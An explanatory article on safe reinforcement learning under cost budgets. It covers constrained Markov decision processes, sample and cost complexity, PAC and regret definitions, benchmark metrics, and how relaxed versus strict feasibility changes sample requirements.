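# Sample Complexity and Cost Complexity in Safe Reinforcement Learning

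## Learning under a cost budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measured harm, called the cost, to stay within a limit. The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) requires the program to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", a method that breaks equipment for weeks during training but produces a safe controller satisfies the definition, as does a method that never breaks anything.

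Methods for learning under a cost budget can be compared by their sample complexity and cost complexity. Sample complexity is the number of interactions an algorithm needs to reach a stated standard of performance with a stated probability. Cost complexity is the total cost it incurs before reaching that standard. The latter term has no settled definition, so anyone who uses it has to say which costs they add up and until when.

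### Trial and error

The learning program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a robot and the room around it, a power grid or a simulated racetrack. At each environment step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each possible action. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to a stopping point, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

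A Markov decision process models this situation with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities of moving between states that depend only on the current state and action. A planner who knew those probabilities could calculate the best policy without acting. A reinforcement learning agent starts without knowing them and has to learn what its actions do by taking them, with each step yielding one sample.

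An agent must explore, because if it always repeated the best action it had found so far, it would never discover a better one. Exploring means taking actions whose results it cannot predict. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated environments for safety research, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and could hit people working nearby. A barrier around the arm prevents this, but it is harder to separate a car in traffic from the people around it.

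### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which the field takes from a 1999 book by Altman. It adds to the ordinary model a cost $c_t$, a number separate from the reward $r_t$, which records unsafe events at step $t$, and a cost budget $d$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

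The goal is to find a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost per episode is at most $d$. A policy that stays within this budget is called feasible. If there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and budget, and a feasible policy must stay within all of them (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, which introduced Safety Gym, uses the simplest kind of cost function. Robots cross a cluttered floor, and the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a feasible policy averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode.

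The budget limits the average cost per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth has an expected cost of 20, so it is feasible when $d=25$. Researchers also study stricter constraints, such as a limit at every step. The meaning of a budget also varies between papers. Theorists often discount costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, so that later costs count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted cost of 100. Without discounting, its cost would reach 1,000 in a single Safety Gym episode. A budget of 25 is therefore a much looser limit under that discounting than in Safety Gym.

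People have to choose the budget $d$, because the mathematics does not determine it. Gu and colleagues warn that a loose budget may fail to keep the agent safe, while a budget of zero can ruin its performance at the task.

### Why the cost stays out of the reward

A simpler alternative to a constraint is to subtract a fine from the reward for every unsafe event and run ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving becomes profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

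Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. A small penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and under a severe one the agent may learn nothing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, show that the right penalty may not even exist. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, where the constraint is exactly met. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising $\cos x+k\sin x$ instead. This function curves downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. For $k<1$ the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the constraint. For $k>1$ it is at $x=0$, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare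 but has the worst possible value of the objective. At $k=1$ the two ends tie, so no $k$ gives the correct answer.

For a small constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with known transition probabilities, a planner can write the problem as a linear program. A suitable penalty on cost then exists, although policies that exceed the budget may achieve exactly the same penalized score as the best policy that stays within it. Policies in modern work are usually neural networks, and the linear-programming theory no longer applies to them.

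Searching for a suitable penalty coefficient also requires extra training. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, where a neural network had to use at most half of its parameters, the search took seven complete training runs, whereas a method built for constraints can need only one. The extra runs would be a bigger problem in safe reinforcement learning on a real machine, because each would incur costs of its own. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties make accountability harder, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a budget from 25 to 40 relaxes it openly.

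The most common remedy is the Lagrangian method, which keeps the fine and makes it adjustable. The algorithm trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each round it updates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and, in practice, an estimate from recent episodes stands in for $J_c$. Overspending raises the fine and underspending lowers it. Since $\lambda$ typically starts at zero, the agent begins with no incentive to avoid harm, and acquires one only after it has gone over budget. That is harmless if all one wants is the policy at the end.

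Some critics argue that constraints may only move the problem of specifying safe behavior from the reward function to the cost function, where omitting a hazard is just as dangerous. Ray and colleagues agree that costs need specifying, but answer that people can teach an agent costs from human data just as they teach it rewards. They also argue that a rule such as not striking a human should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets, though this is a conjecture that their experiments do not test. The case for a constraint is also weaker when no particular level of harm separates acceptable from unacceptable behavior. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty may be better for such soft preferences.

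### The policy and the history behind it

A training run can be judged by whether its final policy has a high expected return, whether that policy is feasible, and what unsafe events occurred during training. Ray and colleagues recommend a separate measure for each, because unsafe events matter even when they happen during training.

The CMDP formula deals with return and feasibility. It places a condition on the policy that solves the problem and none on the hundreds of policies that the agent tries on the way there. To cover training as well, one has to add a condition for every episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do so: if $\pi_n$ is the policy in use in episode $n$, they require

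$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every } n=1,\dots,N .$$

The constraint applies to cost but not to return. An agent may drive slowly and badly for its first hundred episodes, because the wasted time is considered tolerable, but it must satisfy the cost constraint from the first episode.

Most algorithms do not guarantee safety during training. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) distinguishes methods that keep the agent safe while it trains, for example by correcting each dangerous action before the machine carries it out, from methods that violate the constraints in training but end with a policy that respects them. Magliano, Liu and colleagues write in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that methods based on a cost budget guarantee safety only at convergence, and then only in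 probability. According to *ProSh* (2025), Lagrangian methods offer no formal guarantee even for the final policy. A Lagrangian agent may well stay within budget for long stretches in practice, but nobody can guarantee this in advance.

### Real machines and simulators

Whether the costs incurred during training matter depends on where the training takes place. In a laboratory, it is easy to keep training separate from deployment, which means using the finished policy for its real task. On many real systems it is not. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that such systems have no separate training environment. All the data come from the machine that does the real task, often there is only one such machine, and exploratory actions "do not come for free". They also mention control problems in which one step lasts from an hour to several months. At an hour per step, the ten million steps that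 Ray and colleagues gave each of their simpler robots would take more than a thousand years. Because both samples and allowable cost are limited on these systems, an algorithm that reduces one by increasing the other is not obviously an improvement.

A simulator eases the limits on both samples and safety cost, because steps are easy to generate and collisions damage nothing. Engineers who train entirely in simulation and install only the finished policy can reasonably ignore the safety cost of training and focus on whether the policy still performs well and meets its safety constraints on the real machine. Sometimes it does. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a simulator-trained policy in 500 real-world trials on a small wheeled robot. The success rate was 90.0%, compared with 98.3% in simulation, while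 the safety rate was almost the same (99.2% in the real trials and 99.1% in simulation). The test was fairly easy, since the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation.

When the simulator is not accurate enough, training has to continue on the real machine, where it incurs real costs. Wendl and colleagues did this with a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. They started with a cautious policy trained in a simulator and used it as a safe baseline, meaning they assumed it was within the budget from the start. During training, their algorithm handed control back to the baseline whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost threatened to exceed $d$. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its budget throughout and ended with roughly twice the baseline's reward. The guarantee depends on having a baseline policy that is in fact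 within the budget.

Ray and colleagues expected the limits of simulation to lead to more training on real systems. That shift has been slow, at least in robotics, where Magliano and colleagues still describe training on a family of randomised simulators as the basis of most approaches. Safety Gym is itself a simulator, so its robots do no real harm when they enter a hazard. Researchers measure training cost there to estimate the damage the same algorithm would do to a real robot.

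### Three invented learners

In a hypothetical example used in the later comparisons, three learners, A, B and C, each train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 environment steps, with a cost budget of $d=25$ per episode. All three end with the same return, but they differ in the cost they incur during training and in how soon they first reach a return target that the experimenter set before training.

| Learner | Cost in each episode | Episodes until it first reaches the return target |
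|---|---|---|
| A | 25 in every episode | 800 |
| B | 0 and 50 in alternation, beginning with 0 | 600 |
| C | 100 in each of the first 200 episodes, then 5 in each of the other 800 | 300 |

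## Sample complexity and how it is counted

Learners A, B and C needed 800, 600 and 300 episodes to reach their return target. These numbers are not yet sample complexities in the theoretical sense, because a theoretical definition has to deal with two problems. An experimenter picked the target, so nobody knows how far it lies below the best achievable return. The counts also depend on chance, and a second run with different random numbers might give 700 episodes for A instead of 800.

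### Error and chance of failure

The standard definition is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It has two parameters. The error $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in return that one is willing to accept, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the algorithm fails to get that close. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm returns and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

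The sample complexity is the number of samples the algorithm needs so that, in every environment of a given size, it has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of finding a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $\varepsilon=5$ and $\delta=0.01$, for example, it must have at least a 99% chance of finding a policy whose expected return is within 5 of the best.

The number of episodes needed depends much more strongly on $\varepsilon$ than on $\delta$. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound for environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, where the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. In this setting, every algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples that number, because the error of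 an average over $n$ noisy observations shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Cutting $\delta$ tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, only doubles it.

### Counting mistakes instead of waiting for a policy

The PAC definition suits an algorithm that trains, stops and returns a policy. An agent that learns while in use never stops, so the relevant measure is how often it acts badly. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) proposed the sample complexity of exploration for this case, which is the number of steps at which the algorithm makes a mistake. A step counts as a mistake if the algorithm's expected reward from that point on, including the effect of any further learning, is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible from the same state.

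Kakade proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a suitable algorithm keeps this number below a limit that does not depend on how long the algorithm runs. Some mistakes can come late, since an agent may act well for a million steps and then reach a part of the environment it has never seen.

The agent's policy is compared with the best policy from its current state, however it got there. Kakade notes that the guarantee covers only the states the agent visits. This is a serious gap for safety, because a robot that has disabled itself and cannot recover on its own earns the same reward whatever it does, so every later step counts as near-optimal. Resetting the agent at the start of each episode removes this problem in theory, but a real robot would still need to be repaired.

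### Adding the budget

In a CMDP, a policy can have an excellent return and be useless because it costs too much. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, therefore put both conditions inside the probability:

$$\Pr\big(J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ J_c(\hat\pi)\le d+\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy. This version allows relaxed feasibility, so with $d=25$ and $\varepsilon=1$, a policy with an expected cost of 26 is acceptable. Strict feasibility lowers the limit from $d+\varepsilon$ to $d$, which rules out that policy. A sample complexity for a constrained problem is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of feasibility it assumes.

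Kakade's count of mistakes extends in the same way. An episode counts as a mistake if the policy in use has a return more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum or exceeds the budget by more than $\varepsilon$. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues bound the number of these mistakes for an algorithm that learns by acting.

### Steps, episodes and queries

Kakade defines sample complexity as the number of calls to a "sampling model" needed to meet a performance criterion. The sampling model describes how the learner can access the environment. In the hardest case, the agent learns from a single trajectory without resets. In an easier case, it can reset to a starting state, as in all the episodic settings here. With a generative model, it can sample the outcome of any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

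An environment step and a query to a generative model each yield one transition, but the query is often more useful. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* that a learner with a generative model can be as efficient as possible just by sampling every state and action equally often. Without a generative model, a learner's efficiency depends on how it explores. A learner that usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise picks one at random, which is a common rule, can in some environments need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $H$. This number is on the order of $A^{H/2}$, or about a trillion for 4 actions and 40 steps.

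Queries can also be unsafe. One of the two algorithms of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues samples every action in every state the same number of times, including the dangerous ones. This is harmless in a simulator. They developed their second algorithm partly because, on a real system, such states may be unsafe to sample often or impossible to reach without a policy that leads there.

Multiplying by $H$ converts episodes to steps, but this conversion is easy to forget. Jin and colleagues write the lower bound on regret as $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, where $T$ counts steps. Zamir and colleagues write the same bound as $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, where $K$ counts episodes and $T=KH$. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) instead uses $T$ for episodes. The two guarantees of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also differ by a factor of $H$, which disappears when the bad episodes are converted into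 steps.

### From a regret bound to a number of samples

Many theoretical papers bound regret without mentioning sample complexity. Regret is the shortfall in return relative to the best policy, summed over episodes. Suppose a theorem guarantees that after $K$ episodes the regret is at most $c\sqrt K$, where $c$ depends on the size of the environment. A four-step argument, which later papers usually credit to Jin and colleagues, converts this guarantee into a sample complexity bound.

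1. Let $\Delta_k=J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)$ be the shortfall of the policy used in episode $k$. The theorem says that $\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_K\le c\sqrt K$.
2. Divide by $K$. The average shortfall is at most $c/\sqrt K$.
3. Pick one of the $K$ policies uniformly at random and return it. Its expected shortfall equals the average, so it is also at most $c/\sqrt K$.
4. Set $c/\sqrt K=\varepsilon$ and solve for $K$, which gives $K=c^2/\varepsilon^2$.

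With $c=100$ and $\varepsilon=2$, this takes 2,500 episodes, and with $\varepsilon=1$ it takes 10,000. Step 3 chooses a policy at random instead of using the last one because the theorem only limits the sum, so the last policy may be one of the bad ones.

The same steps work for other rates of growth. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that a regret of $fK^{1-\alpha}$ yields about $(f/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}$ episodes, so a regret that grew as $K^{4/5}$ would need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ episodes. For the best rate, Zamir and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ once $K$ is large enough, without the logarithmic factors in earlier results. Putting $c=\sqrt{H^3SA}$ into the formula gives $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, in line with the lower bound above. These expressions are orders of growth,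 not predictions of actual episode counts. The algorithm contains the constants 64 and 4,096, which Zamir and colleagues expect could be much smaller.

Step 3 bounds only the expected shortfall, whereas PAC requires the probability of failure to be small. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $m$ times its mean with probability at most $1/m$. Reducing the expected shortfall to $\varepsilon\delta$ therefore ensures that the shortfall exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. This takes $c^2/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ episodes, which at $\delta=0.01$ is 10,000 times as many as an expected shortfall of $\varepsilon$ requires. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies this dependence on $\delta$ as the weakness of the conversion.

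*Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a method that needs fewer episodes. It first reduces the average shortfall to $\varepsilon/3$, so that a randomly chosen policy fails with probability at most one third. It then repeats the whole run about $3\log(1/\delta)$ times, tests the resulting policies and keeps the best. For $\delta=0.01$, this takes 14 runs of $9c^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes each, or 126 times the basic figure, plus the episodes used for testing.

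Another option is to return all $K$ policies as a mixture and draw one of them before each episode. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) defines its output as such a mixture. The mixture's expected return equals the average over the $K$ policies, so it is within $c/\sqrt K$ of the best whenever the regret bound holds.

Under a cost budget, a policy that breaks the budget can earn more than the best feasible policy, so its shortfall is negative and Markov's inequality no longer applies. The choice between a single policy and a mixture also starts to matter. Suppose learner B's costs of 0 and 50 are the expected costs of the policies it used. An equal mixture of these policies has an expected cost of 25, which just meets the budget, but drawing one policy and keeping it gives an even chance of an expected cost of 50 in every episode. A regret bound for a constrained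 problem therefore needs a matching bound on cost before it can be converted to a sample complexity bound, and even then the result can be loose. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues found that converting another team's regret analysis gave a bound worse than their direct one by a factor of $H^2$.

The conversion also produces only one good policy (or mixture) and does not limit the number of mistakes in Kakade's sense. For example, an agent could act perfectly except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it loses 1 unit of return. Its regret after $K$ episodes is at most $\sqrt K$, an excellent rate, but it never stops making mistakes. Dann and colleagues prove that this can happen under any regret bound that grows without limit. They also point out that in medicine, a few severe complications can produce the same regret as many minor side effects.

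The PAC criterion has the opposite defect: an algorithm can stop learning once it is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, and the small loss in each later episode keeps adding up. Dann and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes with loss above $\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once. With high probability, it implies good PAC and regret bounds.

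### What an experiment can count

All these definitions refer to $J_r(\pi^*)$, the return of the best policy. Nobody knows this value for a simulated robot with a neural network policy, so experimenters use substitutes, each of which measures something slightly different.

The empirical measure closest to the theoretical one is the number of environment steps until the return reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The threshold replaces $J_r(\pi^*)-\varepsilon$, but its distance from the optimum is unknown. A low threshold favours algorithms that learn quickly at first and then plateau. A noisy evaluation can also cross the threshold by luck, and evaluating the policy every 10,000 steps gives ten times as many chances for this as evaluating it every 100,000. Requiring several consecutive evaluations above the threshold reduces this effect.

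Some runs never reach the threshold. Suppose six of ten runs of algorithm X reach it after 2 million steps, and the other four have not reached it when the experiment ends at 10 million. Algorithm Y reaches it after 4 million steps in all ten runs. If the experimenter drops the failed runs, X appears twice as fast as Y. Counting them as 10 million steps each raises X's average to 5.2 million, which is still too low because the failed runs might have needed far longer. A user who restarts after each failure would care about the total steps per success, which for X is 52 million divided by six, or about 8.7 million. The median is 2 million for X and 4 million for Y, and does not show that any runs failed. Whatever summary a paper uses, it must also report the share of runs that succeeded.

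Most benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing the number of steps and comparing the scores at the end. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning, train every algorithm for 500 million steps. They then average the return and cost of the final policy over 128 evaluation episodes. Every run gets a score this way, including the failures. But an algorithm that was finished after 50 million steps looks the same as one that caught up at the last moment, so they also measure the area under the reward curve:

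$$\text{reward efficiency}=\frac{\bar R}{R_{\text{best}}},\qquad\text{where}\quad \bar R=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b R(t)\,dt .$$

In this formula, $R(t)$ is the return in evaluation after $t$ training steps, and training runs from step $a$ to step $b$, so $\bar R$ is the average height of the curve. $R_{\text{best}}$ is the highest final return among the compared methods on the task, with final return averaged over the last tenth of training. Tomilin and colleagues exclude the method that ignores cost from $R_{\text{best}}$, since it would lower the other methods' scores on tasks where acting safely means giving up a lot of return. Reward efficiency is closely related to regret, because the area between the curve and the line at $R_{\text{best}}$ is a regret measured against the best observed method instead of the best possible one.

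That substitution makes a method's score depend on the other methods in the comparison. Suppose the best final return is 100 on each of two tasks. Method P's curve averages 75 on the first task and 30 on the second, for a mean efficiency of 0.525. Method Q's averages 60 and 50, for a mean of 0.55, so Q ranks first. Adding a third method that ends at 200 on the second task halves P's and Q's scores on that task. P's mean falls to 0.45 and Q's to 0.425, so P now ranks above Q.

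Tomilin and colleagues describe the score as relative and say the best method on each task is "pinned near 1 by construction". The second claim does not follow from the formula, because a method that climbs steadily from zero to the best final return over the whole run scores only 0.5. The formula also leaves out cost, so an algorithm can score well while exceeding the cost budget throughout the run. For that reason, they report a separate measure of violations.

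### First arrival and lasting arrival

Learner B's sample complexity depends heavily on the exact criterion, because its even-numbered episodes are over budget. We assume that each learner's return stays at the target once it gets there. The last column below counts the episodes that are short of the target or over budget. This is Kakade's count with the return target in place of the unknown optimum.

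| Learner | First reaches the return target | First reaches it within budget | Stays at the target and within budget from | Bad episodes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 800 | 800 | 799 |
| B | 600 | 601 | never | 800 |
| C | 300 | 300 | 300 | 299 |

By first arrival, B is about 200 episodes faster than A, and adding the budget to the criterion delays B by only one episode. A is ahead by lasting arrival because B never meets the criterion permanently. Their counts of bad episodes are almost equal after 1,000 episodes, but if both continued in the same way for another 1,000, B would add 500 bad episodes and A none. C comes first in every column because its first 200 episodes, which cost four times the budget, are counted only as bad, regardless of how far they exceed the budget.

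Smoothing the curves could lead to yet another conclusion. B's cost averaged over any ten consecutive episodes is exactly 25, so B would appear to be within budget throughout. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on why the cost alternates. If B switches between a policy with cost 0 and one with cost 50, half of its policies are infeasible. But a single policy whose cost is 0 or 50 with equal probability would be feasible, because the budget limits the expected cost. Training costs alone may not distinguish these cases. Doing so requires freezing the policy and running it many times, and on a real machine those test episodes are also samples and can also do harm.

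### Samples, updates and hours

Sample complexity excludes the computation between samples. After collecting data, a learning algorithm makes small changes to its neural networks, called gradient updates, and it can make few or many of them per environment step.

Tomilin and colleagues compared two standard algorithms that differ in which data they learn from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from data that its current policy has just collected. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. In their setup, SAC stored the latest million transitions. It alternated between collecting one transition from each of 2,048 simulated copies of the environment and making 32 gradient updates, each with a batch of 1,024 stored transitions. It therefore used each transition $32\times1{,}024/2{,}048=16$ times on average. Over 500 million steps, this comes to about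 7.8 million updates.

On a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for targets, PPO finished those 500 million steps in 13 minutes and SAC in 41, on the same graphics processor. This difference would not appear on a chart of return against environment steps, but on a chart of return against time, SAC's curve would be about three times as long as PPO's. Neither approach had consistently better final performance across the four tasks used to compare them, with and without a cost constraint.

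Whether environment steps or computing time matters more depends on where the samples come from. The simulated arm acts every 0.02 seconds, so one real arm would need about 116 days of continuous movement for 500 million steps. An algorithm that needed half the steps would save 58 days, and an extra 28 minutes of computation would be negligible. In the simulator, the steps run quickly and the 28 minutes make up most of the total time. Kakade made a similar distinction in 2003, noting that when the learner already has a full model of the environment, the number of samples measures computation, because the computer has to calculate each one. Faster simulators widen the difference between the two measures. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their whole set of experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken close to a year on the older benchmark Safety-Gymnasium,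 for the same number of environment steps.

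## How constraints change the number of samples needed

A cost budget can leave the number of samples a learner needs almost unchanged, or multiply it by hundreds or thousands. The increase depends mainly on whether the final policy may go slightly over budget (relaxed feasibility) or must stay within it (strict feasibility). The results in this section concern only the policy an algorithm returns at the end, so the algorithm may exceed the budget while it learns.

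### How a small error in cost does damage

Without a budget, a learner that estimates every policy's return to within 1 of its true value can pick the policy that looks best and lose at most 2 in return. When there is a budget $d$, the best feasible policy often has an expected cost of exactly $d$, because a policy with cost to spare could usually earn a higher return by taking more risk. Even a slight underestimate of cost can then lead the learner to choose a policy that is over budget.

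This example adapts one from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022). A robot chooses between two routes at the start of each episode, and its expected cost must stay within a budget of 25. The fast route has a return of 100 and an expected cost of 30. The careful route has a return of 0 and an expected cost of 20. The best feasible policy takes each route half the time, for an expected return of 50 and an expected cost of 25.

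A learner that estimates the careful route's cost as 19 instead of 20 takes the fast route 6 times out of 11. Its estimated expected cost equals the budget, but its true expected cost is 25.45, which is over the budget. With an estimate of 21, it takes the fast route only 4 times out of 9. That policy is feasible, but its return is 44.4, which is 5.6 less than it would be with the correct estimate.

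Now suppose the routes cost 26 and 24. The best policy still takes each half the time. But if a learner overestimates the careful route's cost by 1, its estimate for that route equals the whole budget, so it never takes the fast route and loses the entire return of 50. With a slightly larger error, no policy appears feasible.

The same error does more damage in the second case because the safest policy is closer to the budget. The distance between them is

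$$\zeta = d-\min_{\pi}J_c(\pi),$$

which theorists call the Slater constant. It is 5 in the first version of the example and 1 in the second.

### Tightening the budget

A learner that must not exceed the budget $d$ can plan for a smaller one, $d-\Delta$. If its cost estimates are accurate to within $\Delta$, any policy whose estimated cost meets the smaller budget also meets the original one.

The margin reduces the return. If the routes cost 30 and 20, planning for a cost of 24 instead of 25 means taking the fast route 40% of the time, which lowers the return from 50 to 40. If the routes cost 26 and 24, it means never taking the fast route.

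A short argument limits this loss in general. Suppose returns lie between 0 and $H$. Before each episode, choose the safest policy with probability $\Delta/\zeta$ and the best feasible policy otherwise. The safest policy costs $\zeta$ less than the budget, so this mixture has an expected cost of at most $d-\Delta$. Its return is at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ below the best. To keep the loss within $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to choose

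$$\Delta\le\frac{\varepsilon\zeta}{H}.$$

The learner then has to estimate costs to within $\Delta$, which can be far smaller than $\varepsilon$. Halving an error requires four times as many samples, so this requires about $(\varepsilon/\Delta)^2=H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many samples as estimating them to within $\varepsilon$. Halving the gap $\zeta$ therefore quadruples the number of samples. If the gap is zero, the learner has no room for a margin.

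### Relaxed feasibility

Under relaxed feasibility, the learner needs no margin, and a budget adds little to the number of samples needed. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues proved an early bound of this kind for episodes of $H$ steps. Their algorithm queries a generative model and estimates a model of the environment from the observed frequencies. Because the estimated model may have no feasible policy even if the real environment has one, the algorithm considers every model within the estimation error and searches for the model and policy that together give the highest return within the budget. The real environment is very probably among these models, so the search very probably finds a solution.

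For $m$ constraints and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,S^2AH^3\log\frac{12(m+2)SAH}{\delta}$$

samples. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm. The proof bounds the chance of a bad estimate separately for the return and for each cost, then adds up these chances. Extra constraints mean that each chance must be smaller, but reducing a chance of failure takes few samples. With 100 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and $\delta=0.01$, going from 1 constraint to 100 raises the bound by only 19%.

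The factor $S^2$ is a larger concern, because learning without constraints requires only a factor of $S$. The usual proof for unconstrained problems relies on choosing the best action separately in each state. A budget applies to the whole episode, so the best action in one state depends on the cost the policy incurs in other states. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore required accurate estimates for all policies at once, which takes more data.

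Vaswani and colleagues removed the extra factor of $S$ for a single constraint. They also assume a generative model, but they discount returns and costs by $\gamma$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$.

1. Sample every action in every state equally often and build an estimated model.
2. Add a small random amount to each reward.
3. Loosen the budget by $3\varepsilon/8$.
4. Run the Lagrangian method inside the estimated model. For the current fine $\lambda$, compute the policy that maximises return minus $\lambda$ times cost, then adjust $\lambda$ and round it to the nearest point on a grid. Repeat.
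5. Return an equal mixture of all the policies computed in step 4.

Only the first step uses samples. In the fourth step, each value of $\lambda$ gives an unconstrained problem, for which strong results already exist. The algorithm uses the same data to compute a policy and to evaluate it, so lucky data can make a policy look better than it is. The random amounts in step 2 help with this because they very probably make one action in each state clearly better than the others. The grid leaves a finite number of problems to check. Vaswani and colleagues therefore need accurate estimates only for the policies that solve these problems, not for every possible policy.

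The amount of loosening is chosen so that the errors add up to $\varepsilon$. The best feasible policy's estimated cost may be up to $3\varepsilon/8$ over budget, and the loosening keeps that policy eligible. The Lagrangian method may overshoot by another $\varepsilon/4$, and the returned policy's real cost may be $3\varepsilon/8$ higher than its estimate, so its real cost is at most $d+\varepsilon$.

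The algorithm needs

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

queries, where $\tilde O$ means that the expression leaves out constant factors and further logarithms. This matches the known lower bound for learning without any constraint. Under relaxed feasibility, then, a single budget does not change the order of the number of samples needed.

### Strict feasibility

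For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues use the same algorithm but tighten the budget instead of loosening it. Their proof sketch sets the margin at $\Delta=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta/40$, although the theorem itself has 20 in place of 40. Apart from the constant, this is the $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ derived above. The Lagrangian method may use up a fifth of the margin and the estimation error the other four fifths, which leaves the real cost at or below $d$. The number of queries rises to

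$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

This bound is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times the relaxed bound. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the gap $\zeta$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the two bounds are equal at that value.

The guarantee applies only to the mixture the algorithm returns. Each policy in the mixture solves an unconstrained problem, so some may exceed the budget on their own, as half of learner B's policies do.

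The algorithm also requires the value of $\zeta$. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner can estimate it well enough with $\tilde O(SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2))$ extra queries. The learner ignores reward and minimizes cost alone, estimating the lowest achievable cost more and more precisely. It stops when the estimated gap between that cost and the constraint limit is at least nine times the estimation error.

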